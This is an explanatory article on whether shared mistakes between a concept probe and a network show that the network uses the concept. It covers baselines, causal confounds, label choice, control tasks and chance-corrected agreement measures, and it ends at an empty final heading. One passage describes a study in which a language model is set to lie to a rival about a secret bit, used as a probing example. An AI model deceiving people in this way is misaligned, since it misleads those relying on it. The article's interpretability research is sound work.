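# Shared mistakes between a concept probe and a neural network as evidence that the network uses the concept

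## What a concept probe shows, and why mistakes might show more

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a human concept, such as "striped" or "true", from a neural network's internal activity. Interpretability researchers train these probes to find out what a network has learned about the world. But a probe can predict a concept accurately even when the network doesn't use that concept to produce its answers. One possible way to test whether a network uses a concept is to check whether the network and the probe make mistakes on the same inputs.

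### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. A network that names the species of a bird in a photograph, for example, receives the photograph as a long list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. The second layer processes that list in the same way. The last layer produces one score per species, and the species with the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers that a layer produces for a given photograph are its activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of photographs, which are labelled only by species and not by features such as bills, plumage or feet.

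Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this network registers webbed feet. She labels a few thousand photographs "webbed" or "not webbed", runs them through the network and stores the activations of one layer, say the tenth. Then she trains a second, much smaller classifier on the stored activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant, and labels the photograph "webbed" when the result is above zero. Training changes only w and b, not the network, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

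She scores the probe on photographs it was not trained on, and she needs a baseline to compare the score with. If four birds in five have no webs, a probe that always outputs "not webbed" is right 80% of the time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes two stricter comparisons, one with a probe on a copy of the network with random weights and one with a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Alain and Bengio found that even the layers of a completely untrained network reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2% on a standard set of handwritten digits.

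### Encoding and use

When the probe clearly beats such baselines, the layer encodes webbed feet, meaning that anyone with the activations can predict the label. The network uses the concept if changing its internal representation of webbed feet would change the species it names on at least some photographs. Probe accuracy cannot show whether this happens because, as Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe after the network and separately from it, and they score the probe without reference to the network's own answer.

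Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguish four things that are easy to confuse. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages can read, and later stages may actually read it. A linear probe tests for information in one particular format, but doesn't test whether later stages read it. In their example, the brain of a rat in a maze may hold an easily readable record of the walls' texture that doesn't help it find the food.

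The bird network could be in the same position. Webbed feet go together with flat bills and watery backgrounds, so a layer that encodes bills and backgrounds will encode webbed feet as a by-product, whether or not any later layer uses that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, recovered the tense of verbs with about 80% accuracy from networks whose training task did not require it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports quantities that a probe reads well but whose removal barely changes the network's behaviour. Inspecting the probe's weights is not enough to show use either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is not Causality*, found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive the language model's answers.

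### Two senses of "human concept"

The phrase "human concept" can mean a set of labels that people wrote down, or the category as people apply it when they look at a picture, including their typical mistakes. These two meanings can give different answers for a coot, which swims like a duck but has separate lobes on its toes instead of webbing. A careful labeler would mark it "not webbed", but someone who glances at the photograph may well say "webbed". A probe that classifies the coot as "webbed" is wrong according to the label but agrees with the person who glanced.

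Probe research mostly uses labels, some of which are far removed from anyone's judgement of the picture. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, built the concept "snakes" by pooling 17 snake classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They built a second concept, a transition from fine to coarse detail within an image, from the pictures that most strongly activated certain neurons in a different network. It is harder to capture a category as people apply it. Baker and colleagues, for example, mention that people see faces in electric outlets. To find out whether a network has the concept of a face in this sense, one would have to know how it responds to outlets, and a score on ordinary photographs of faces would not help.

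People's mistakes also have a pattern, which they share more with each other than with networks. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared how people and image networks classified the same 1,280 pictures, each of which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The paper measured error consistency, which is the agreement between two readers (probes, networks or people) on which inputs they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement. Pairs of people scored 0.331 on average, while people paired with the standard image network ResNet-50 scored 0.068. Although the network was trained on labels that people wrote, its mistakes matched theirs little more than chance would predict, at least on pictures this unusual.

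### The argument from mistakes

Suppose the researcher now checks, for each test photograph, whether the probe was right about the feet and whether the network was right about the species. On a clear picture of a mallard, both are right. This is almost no evidence that the network uses the concept. Mallards do have webbed feet, so the probe and the network would both be right even if they reached their answers in unrelated ways.

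Then she comes to a mallard in tall grass, with blades crossing its feet. The probe outputs "not webbed" and the network outputs "pheasant". Both are wrong, so the truth cannot explain this pair of outputs. It may be a coincidence, since a probe and a network that each fail on a tenth of the items will both fail on about one in a hundred by chance. But if joint failures happen more often than that, something other than chance must be causing them. One possible cause is that the network represented the feet incorrectly in these pictures, and both the probe and the later layers read that representation.

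Philosophers have a related idea. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a network represents something: its activations carry information about the thing, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the thing. Harding includes misrepresentation because it should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper leaves this criterion out on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. This objection has some force for the mallard too. A wrong representation of the feet explains the answer "pheasant" only if the later layers use it, and whether they do is what the researcher is trying to find out.

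The practice of looking at single mistakes comes from the study of hearing. In 1964 the psychologist David Green called for a "molecular psychophysics". Psychophysics relates people's judgements to physical stimuli, and Green wanted it to predict a listener's response on each trial, or item, as well as the overall percentage correct. He called experiments that report only averages "molar". According to Geirhos and colleagues, he also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became good.

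An average can hide how listeners make their decisions, as Wright and Saberi (1999) show in *Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers*. Four listeners had to decide which of two bursts of sound contained a faint tone. Each burst also contained a masking sound from a set of at most ten. When the tone was weak and the two maskers differed, most listeners relied more on the maskers than on the tone, because they tended to treat certain maskers as more likely to contain a tone. If the tone happened to be in a favoured masker, they answered correctly and seemed to have heard it. Their habit was apparent only from the trials where the tone was in the other burst and they answered incorrectly.

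### Four causal arrangements behind shared mistakes

Shared mistakes beyond the number that luck would give can come about in at least four ways, and only one of them is use.

The network may use the concept. In that case, a middle layer represents the mallard's feet, and the grass makes that representation wrong. Because the probe and the later layers both use this representation, the probe outputs "not webbed" and the network outputs "pheasant".

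The probe and the network may also both fail because the photograph is hard. At dusk the feet and the plumage are both dim, so the probe can misjudge the feet while a network that relies entirely on plumage gets the species wrong. The bad light is all that these two failures have in common. Agreement of this kind can be very strong. The highest error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, two image networks that differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Neither network has access to the other's activations, so their agreement must come from the pictures and from what the networks have in common, such as their training data.

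A third possibility is that the early layers lose information that both the probe and the network need. Alain and Bengio stress that a network adds no new information about its input from one layer to the next. If X is the input, Y the activations of one layer and Z the activations of a later layer computed from Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does: I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose an early layer blurs thin lines, such as the edge of a web or the outline of a distant bill. On a photograph of a mallard far out on a lake, the probe at layer ten then misses the web, and the network misses the bill it would have used to identify the species. The photograph itself is fine, and a person or another network might easily get both answers right.

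Finally, the probe may read the network's decision after the network has made it. Activations in the last layers largely reflect the species that the network is about to output. A probe on those layers can score well by learning which species have webbed feet, and when the network picks the wrong species, the probe's answer will tend to match that species' feet. The two sets of mistakes may then match almost perfectly even if the network never represented feet. Consistent with this, Konz and colleagues found that their probe for snakes grew more accurate with every step towards the output. They suggest this was probably because they had assembled the concept from classes that the network was learning to predict. Their probe for the transition from fine to coarse detail, which is not a class, was most accurate in the middle layers and then declined. The closest agreement a researcher is likely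 to find may therefore arise without the network using the concept.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". To show why similar errors are not sufficient, they cite Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different steps but always produce the same output. The argument for necessity is that two systems with the same strategy should get the same items wrong, so an overlap no greater than chance rules out a common strategy.

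They connect this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two things must have a causal explanation, though one need not directly cause the other. For the bird network, this means we can infer some causal link from surplus shared mistakes, but not which of the four arrangements produces it. Geirhos and colleagues describe their own reasoning as the inverse of Reichenbach's. The inverse is a weaker inference, because concluding from no correlation that there is no common strategy also requires assuming that any link would show up in the data, without being cancelled by an opposing influence or hidden by noise.

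Noise is a serious worry with probes. A trained probe always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so noise here means mistakes specific to the probe. Wrong labels or too few training examples can cause them, and so can the probe's linear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe may fail on structure that is present in the activations but that linear probes can't recover well.

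Suppose the bird network relies so heavily on the feet that it names the wrong species exactly when its representation of the feet is wrong, which happens on 10 photographs out of 100. A perfect probe of that representation makes the same 10 mistakes, while chance would produce one shared mistake on average. If noise reverses the probe's answer on a random fifth of the photographs, the probe is wrong on average on 8 of the original 10 and 18 of the other 90. It then makes 26 mistakes and shares 8 of them with the network, compared with 2.6 expected by chance. If noise reverses two fifths of the answers, the probe makes 42 mistakes and shares 6, compared with 4.2 expected by chance. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 photographs, even though the network relies on the feet just as completely in all three cases.

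## Choosing the probe, the items and the mistakes to compare

The bird researcher's probe outputs "webbed" or "not webbed", while her network outputs the name of a species. To count shared mistakes, she needs a rule for which wrong species, if any, should follow from a wrong reading of the feet. She also has to choose the labels that train the probe, the layer it reads and the photographs on which she scores it. Any of these choices can raise or lower the agreement without any change to the network.

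### From a wrong concept to a wrong answer

The rule is simplest when the probe and the network answer the same question. A present-tense English verb takes its number from its subject, so a language model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" has treated a singular subject as plural. A probe for the subject's number can make the same mistake. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained such probes on an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time. Averaged over the words of the sentence, a probe on the model's upper layer got the number right 90% of the time when the model preferred the right verb form and 62% of the time when it preferred the wrong one.

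Sometimes the rule covers only one kind of task mistake. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small language models on synthetic word problems whose reference solutions compute only the quantities that the question needs. Before the model writes its first step, a probe predicts whether a given quantity is needed. If the model then computes an unneeded quantity, the probe should have labelled it "needed". On this type of problem, the probe was right about 90 to 99% of the time overall. It was right only 17 to 49% of the time on unneeded quantities that the models included in otherwise correct solutions. The fairest comparison would be with the unneeded quantities that the models left out, because the overall figure also includes needed ones.

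When several concepts together define the answer, the researcher can combine their probes to predict the network's answer. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested this approach on drawings from 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax" has ovals where a "blick" has rectangles. If the shape probe outputs "rectangle" for a dax and the other two probes are right, the network should answer "blick". This prediction is demanding because it specifies which wrong answer the network should give. Combining probes also compounds their errors, so three probes that are each right on 95% of items, and that err independently, are all right on only about 86%.

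The 18 classes use every combination of three layouts, three shapes and two edges, so any set of probe outputs corresponds to a class. With birds, some combinations match no species, such as webbed feet with a pheasant's bill and a hawk's plumage. The researcher has to decide in advance whether such a combination predicts that the network will choose the nearest species or only that it will make some mistake.

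Most concepts are only one of many that contribute to a network's answer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues) gives an explanation of the answer "bedroom" that is a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts. A mistake about one concept in such a sum changes the score but usually not the answer. Suppose "mallard" typically leads the next species by 2 points, and misreading the feet lowers its score by 0.5. The network still answers "mallard" except on photographs where the lead was already below 0.5. A count of wrong answers would show very little agreement with the probe's mistakes, even though the network uses the feet every time. The researcher should instead check whether the lead is smaller on photographs where the probe is wrong.

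She can estimate how large the shift should be. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard measure, the directional derivative ∇h(a)·v. Here a is the list of activations, h(a) is the score that the later layers compute for one class, and v is the probe's list of weights. The derivative is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move slightly in the direction of v. This rate can differ between photographs, and it holds only for small changes.

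### Which labels to train on

True labels are the usual choice, and they give "mistake" a fixed meaning. People's labels suit a study of the category as people apply it, but they include people's mistakes. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to name new drawings. The majority answer matched the true class 63% of the time, and people regularly confused two classes that differ only in whether the edge is clean or fuzzy. A probe trained on these answers would learn the same confusion. If the network also confused the two classes, the shared mistakes would show that it resembles people on these drawings, not that it uses the concept. People also disagree with each other. Klein (2026) reports in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a single crowd worker judging restaurant reviews agreed with the majority of four others about 90% of the time.

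The third option is to train the probe on the network's own outputs. The researcher could label a photograph "webbed" whenever the network names a species with webbed feet. This would make the test circular, because a good probe would have learned to repeat the network's mistakes. The two would agree even if the network identified ducks by plumage alone.

Such probes have legitimate uses. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained one to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its activations before it gave that answer. The probe reached 88% accuracy, against 28% for the same probe trained on random labels, which is good evidence that it was reading the answer from the activations. But the probe was trained to match the model's answers, whether right or wrong, so it learned to copy any mistake the two share.

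True labels can also introduce circularity unnoticed. If the network is right on every training photograph, the true labels and the labels implied by its outputs are identical, so the training data doesn't determine which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A language model sees a secret bit and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. On ally trials, the truth and the expected answer are the same.

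Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on ally trials only, then scored it on rival trials by its AUROC, the probability that a random item labelled 1 scores higher than a random item labelled 0 (0.5 is chance). On a model that answered every rival trial falsely, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 at the final layer, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples.

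The remedy is to include training items that the network gets wrong, with their true labels. But this trains the probe to find any correct information that remains in the layer when the network fails, so the probe will share fewer of the network's mistakes even if the network uses the concept.

### Probes for arithmetic errors

An experiment in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) lets us work out how much the labels matter. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and all but one of these wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. A random sample of 800 sums would have contained only about eight mistakes, so the researchers selected 800 in which right and wrong answers were equally common and the hundreds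 digits of the model's answers were evenly spread. They recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes the total, and trained two sets of probes at each of the 26 layers on 70% of these sums. One set learned to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and the other learned to predict the hundreds digit of the correct total.

In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90%, although the two digits differed on half of the sums. The model got about 120 of the 240 test sums wrong. The probe for the correct digit was wrong on at most 24 sums, so it shared at most a fifth of the model's mistakes. The probe for the model's digit missed about 19 sums, so it reproduced at least 101 of the 120 wrong digits. Both probes used the same model and the same sums, and only their labels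 differed.

It is also unclear whether the probe for the correct digit reads an answer that the model has already computed or adds the numbers itself. If it does the addition, its mistakes give no information about the model. In layer 5, Sun and colleagues' small neural-network probes recovered the digits of the two original numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have been able to predict the total there, but accuracy on the total became high only in the deeper layers.

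They conclude that the probes are not simply doing the arithmetic, but that the evidence does not establish a clean representation of the correct answer either. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the total, which the model itself may fail to decode fully. Their test assumes that a probe could learn to add from 560 training sums. If it could not, its failure at layer 5 would be unsurprising, and it might do better at a deeper layer only because less of the addition was left to do.

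Other studies also find the correct answer in the activations when the model's output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials that the model got wrong, and the probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of them. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) trained its probes on an unselected mix of trials. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added random text and asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. On the trials that the models got wrong, median probe accuracy across 14 models was 29%, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap between the two studies to the training items. For testing whether a network uses a concept, though, an unselected mix with true labels is the safer choice, because a probe trained only on the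 network's mistakes is trained not to share them.

### Fixing the items and the layer in advance

Only the probe's mistakes on held-out items count, and the layer needs to be chosen before agreement is measured. If a researcher measures agreement at 26 layers and reports the highest value, that value is partly due to luck. It also probably comes from a late layer, where the probe can read the network's decision.

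Ravulapalli and colleagues split 600 trials into three equal parts. They trained probes at every layer on the first part, chose the layer with the second part by accuracy, retrained the probe on both parts and reported results only on the last 200 trials. The chosen layer changed between repeated runs for 10 of the 16 models, so accuracy alone does not identify a layer very reliably. Accuracy also tends to favour late layers when the concept is closely tied to the answer, as Konz and colleagues' snake probe showed. It might be better here to choose the earliest layer whose accuracy is close to the maximum, and to write that rule down before looking at any agreement.

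The researcher should also use the same probe in every condition she compares. Jayabahu gave a language model 14 versions of its instructions. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both the refitted and the fixed probe were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. If the researcher trained one probe on clear photographs and another on grassy ones, a difference in agreement could come entirely from the probes.

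### Probe capacity and control tasks

The more complex a probe is, the more of the task it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. The real task was to label words in English text as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

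| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but was much better at learning arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer, training on fewer examples and penalising large weights all helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not help reliably.

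*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for looking little like language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were used on a network with random weights. So control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, and selectivity is more useful for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing two networks.

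More recent work designs the control to test for a specific shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes predicted success just from a state's position in the model's written reasoning. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

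For the bird network, the obvious shortcut is to infer webbed feet from the species. To test for this, the researcher can randomly label each species "webbed" or "not webbed" and train a control probe on these labels. If the control probe does well on new photographs, the layer identifies the species, and her real probe may be using the shortcut.

A probe can also be too simple. In the arithmetic experiment, ordinary linear regression failed at every layer because the model arranges the digits roughly in a circle. A probe that reads the angle on that circle has few parameters and did about as well as a small neural network. The linear probe's mistakes would have come from its linear form. Training a second, nonlinear probe is an easy way to check for this problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this, and in one comparison the nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and the linear probe 0.961, so the linear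 form reduced the score very little.

### Probes that respond to irrelevant features

A selective, accurate probe may still respond to something other than its concept. Let T be 1 for webbed feet and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when the photograph shows water and 0 otherwise. A probe that computes T + 0.5N gives every webbed bird at least 1 and every other bird at most 0.5. It ranks the photographs perfectly, but its score also rises when there is water. Klein uses this argument to introduce an experiment on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in which the irrelevant feature is called a nuisance.

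In one setting, the probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, and gender was the nuisance variable. Klein trained them on data in which occupation and gender matched the stereotype 90% of the time, then edited only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in new biographies. For Qwen, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, but the edits moved their scores by 9 to 42% of the average distance between surgeons' and nurses' scores. In restaurant reviews, rewriting what the reviewer said about the food moved the scores of equally accurate "service" probes by 54 to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to the edits ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings, so accuracy did not reliably indicate which probes were more sensitive.

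The main cause was the training data. When Klein trained the probes on data where concept and nuisance were uncorrelated, the net shift fell to within 8% in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it still reached 28% for some probes. Language models made most of the edits and judged their quality, so the exact sizes of the shifts are less certain than the pattern.

Klein studied what the probes respond to, not what the models use, but the findings also matter for shared mistakes. If most of the researcher's webbed birds are on water, her probe may label a pheasant beside a pond "webbed". A network that relies on water may call the same bird a duck, so the two would share a mistake because of the water rather than the bird's feet.

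She can balance the training set so that half the birds in each group are on water. If she can't, she can choose among probes by their accuracy on the conflicting cases, which are webbed birds on land and other birds on water. In Klein's experiment, this reduced sensitivity to the nuisance wherever it had been substantial, and lowered AUROC by an average of at most 0.012.

A probe's direction also depends on the images used to train it. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for 32 concepts on one scene-recognition network, using two image collections. The probes predicted their concepts well, with mean AUROCs above 0.85, but the two probes for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. Nicolson and colleagues found in a skin-cancer application that the choice of negative examples can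 change what a probe's direction means. For example, a probe that separates ducks from random photographs may learn "waterbird", while one that separates ducks from coots has to learn something closer to feet. Training two probes for the same concept on different collections shows which mistakes depend on the collection, and those mistakes are poor evidence about the network.

### Items that are neither too easy nor too hard

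A model with near-perfect accuracy makes too few mistakes to compare. Ravulapalli and colleagues decided in advance to report probe accuracy on failures only for models expected to get at least 30 of the final 200 trials wrong. Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time, which meant about four wrong trials, so they reported no figure for it. The number of mistakes needed to test agreement also depends on how much agreement would occur by chance.

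When accuracy is near chance, there are many mistakes to compare, but comparing them reveals little. Lovering and Pavlick note that if a network cannot tell ovals from rectangles at all, the probe and the classifier may both be guessing. The two will then often disagree, even if both depend on the same uninformative representation.

The probe is often less accurate than the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well classifiers predicted concepts and species in a standard collection of bird photographs. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The concept classifiers used a general-purpose image network rather than one trained on these birds, so the gap may be smaller in the researcher's own network. Even so, she may well need to make the items harder for the network and choose a more visible concept for the probe.

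Items can become harder while the concept stays the same. A noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cabinets" above, makes agreement harder without changing the subject's number. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still appear to struggle with complex sentences that are also hard for people. Word problems can require more steps without changing what "needed for the answer" means.

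For birds, the researcher can use grass, distance or dim light to make the feet harder to see, as long as part of each foot remains visible. Adding coots or cartoon ducks would also lower accuracy, but partly because people would disagree about the label. A reasonable check is to ask whether someone who saw the same bird up close would still give the label she recorded.

The other option is to collect more of the network's natural mistakes, as Sun and colleagues did. This keeps the inputs ordinary but changes the ratio of mistakes to correct answers. If the researcher selects photographs only by whether the network was right, the probe's error rates among the network's mistakes and among its correct answers both stay the same on average. Overall agreement changes, because a network that errs on 1% of photographs now errs on half of the sample. She must not use the probe's answers in the selection,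 since picking photographs that both got wrong would create the agreement she wants to measure.

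## Correcting agreement for chance

Once the researcher has fixed the probe, the labels and the photographs, they can sort each photograph by whether the probe was right about the feet and whether the network was right about the species. The table below shows the result for the 100 photographs in the earlier example. In that example, the network names the wrong species exactly when it misrepresents the feet, and noise reverses a fifth of the probe's answers.

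| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Probe wrong | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The probe and the network agree on 80 photographs, counting those both get right and those both get wrong. Most of this agreement would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are usually right. If p₁ is the probe's accuracy and p₂ is the network's, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. Here it is 0.74 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.692.

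Kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that could exist:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For this table, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.692) / 0.308 = 0.35. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure agreement between people who sort things into categories. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers from people and image networks, and called the result error consistency.

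### Kappa as a rescaled covariance

Let q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂ be the error rates, and let d be the share of items that both readers get wrong. If we score each item 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the covariance of the two readers' scores is C = d − q₁q₂, where q₁q₂ is the share of joint mistakes we would expect if the readers erred independently. In the table, C is 0.08 − 0.026 = 0.054.

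If the accuracies stay the same, every extra item in the "both wrong" cell requires an extra item in the "both right" cell. Both cells therefore exceed their expected share by C, and observed agreement exceeds expected agreement by 2C. The denominator of kappa, 1 minus expected agreement, equals p₁q₂ + q₁p₂, which is the chance that two unrelated readers disagree. So

kappa = 2C / (p₁q₂ + q₁p₂).

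This means that once we know the two accuracies, the joint successes contain no information that is not already in the joint failures.

The correlation of errors is the same covariance divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations: ρ = C / √(p₁q₁p₂q₂). In the table, ρ is 0.41. The correlation equals kappa when the two accuracies match, and otherwise it is further from zero.

One use of the correlation is to separate joint mistakes that come from high error rates from those that come from overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of joint mistakes as

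d = q₁q₂ + ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂).

This correction has been applied to pairs of language models that judge false claims, using either the models' outputs or probes on their activations. If one set of judgments is wrong on 10% of the claims and the other on 5%, both will be wrong on 0.5% of the claims if their mistakes are independent, and on 5% if the first set shares every mistake in the second.

### The highest value that the accuracies allow

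Two readers can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. In the table, the network makes 10 mistakes, so d can't exceed 0.10 and C can't exceed 0.074. This limits kappa to 0.48 and the correlation to 0.56. Each observed value is 73% of its maximum. Gorbett and colleagues report this ratio for the correlation, and it is useful alongside kappa whenever the accuracies differ.

Geirhos and colleagues derived limits on kappa from the expected agreement alone. Those limits are looser, because different pairs of accuracies can produce the same expected agreement. For example, two readers who are each about 81% accurate also have an expected agreement of 0.692, but their kappa can reach 1. The researcher knows both accuracies, so she can calculate the tighter limit.

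Kappa also has a lower limit. When the probe and the network both make few mistakes, those mistakes would rarely overlap even by chance, so kappa can't fall far below zero. If both are 90% accurate, its minimum is about −0.11. It can reach −1 only if both are exactly 50% accurate.

If only one of the probe and the network is perfect, they share no mistakes and none are expected by chance, so kappa is zero. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A kappa of zero from a nearly perfect network is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the concept.

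### The odds ratio

The odds ratio measures how strongly the probe's mistakes are associated with the network's. The odds that the probe is wrong are 8 to 2, or 4, when the network is wrong and 18 to 72, or 0.25, when the network is right. Dividing 4 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 16, where 1 would mean that the mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose the researcher collects more photographs until she has 50 that the network gets wrong and 50 that it gets right. The probe still fails on 80% of the network's mistakes and 20% of its correct answers, which are now 40 and 10 photographs. The odds ratio is still 16, but kappa has risen from 0.35 to 0.60 and the correlation from 0.41 to 0.60.

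The odds ratio is therefore safer when researchers select items by whether the network was right, as Sun and colleagues did with their sums. But it has no upper limit, and a single empty cell can make it infinite. In this example, a noiseless probe would have an infinite odds ratio whether the network made 10 mistakes or one.

### Kappa as a probability of copying

A kappa of 0.35 is hard to interpret by itself. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) relates kappa to a simple model with two readers. On each item, the second reader copies the first reader's result, right or wrong, with probability c. Otherwise, the second reader's result is random, with a chance of being right equal to the first reader's accuracy.

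Suppose two readers each have accuracy p and error rate q, and one copies the other's result on a fraction c of the items and is independent on the rest. The chance that both are wrong is q(c + (1 − c)q). Subtracting the q² expected by luck leaves a covariance of cpq, so kappa is 2cpq / 2pq = c. A kappa of 0.35 between equally accurate readers is therefore what we would see if one copied the other's result on 35% of the items, though a common cause can produce the same table without any copying.

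When the accuracies differ, kappa also depends on the mismatch:

kappa = c × f, where f = 2p₁q₁ / (p₁q₂ + q₁p₂).

Here reader 2 copies reader 1's results, and p₂ is reader 2's accuracy after copying. In the bird table, if the probe copies the network, f is 0.58 and c is 0.60. If the network copies the probe, f is 1.25 and c is 0.28. A mismatch can therefore make kappa smaller or larger than the copying probability.

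The researcher can also read both copying probabilities from the table. The probe is wrong on 80% of the network's mistakes and 20% of its correct answers, a difference of 60 percentage points. The network is wrong on 31% of the photographs the probe gets wrong and 3% of those the probe gets right, a difference of 28 points. Both differences are below 100 points only because the probe is noisy.

The factor f equals 1 when the copied reader is right on exactly half of the items, regardless of the other reader's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people get right half of the time when comparing networks with people. The bird network is right on half of the balanced photographs above, so kappa there equals the copying probability of 0.60.

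### Which measure to use

Kappa is preferable when the accuracies are close, because it then has the copying interpretation and can be compared with published error consistencies. The correlation is better for estimating how many joint mistakes would disappear without the overlap. When the accuracies are far apart, either value should be reported with the maximum it could reach at those accuracies.

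Geirhos and colleagues left the correlation out of their paper because earlier work had shown that it is an unsuitable measure of agreement. This is a good reason for numerical measurements, since a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one. The objection is much weaker for right and wrong answers, because the correlation of errors reaches 1 only if the two readers fail on exactly the same items.

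The researcher should publish the four counts, because readers can calculate all of these measures from them but cannot recover the counts from kappa alone.

### A real table

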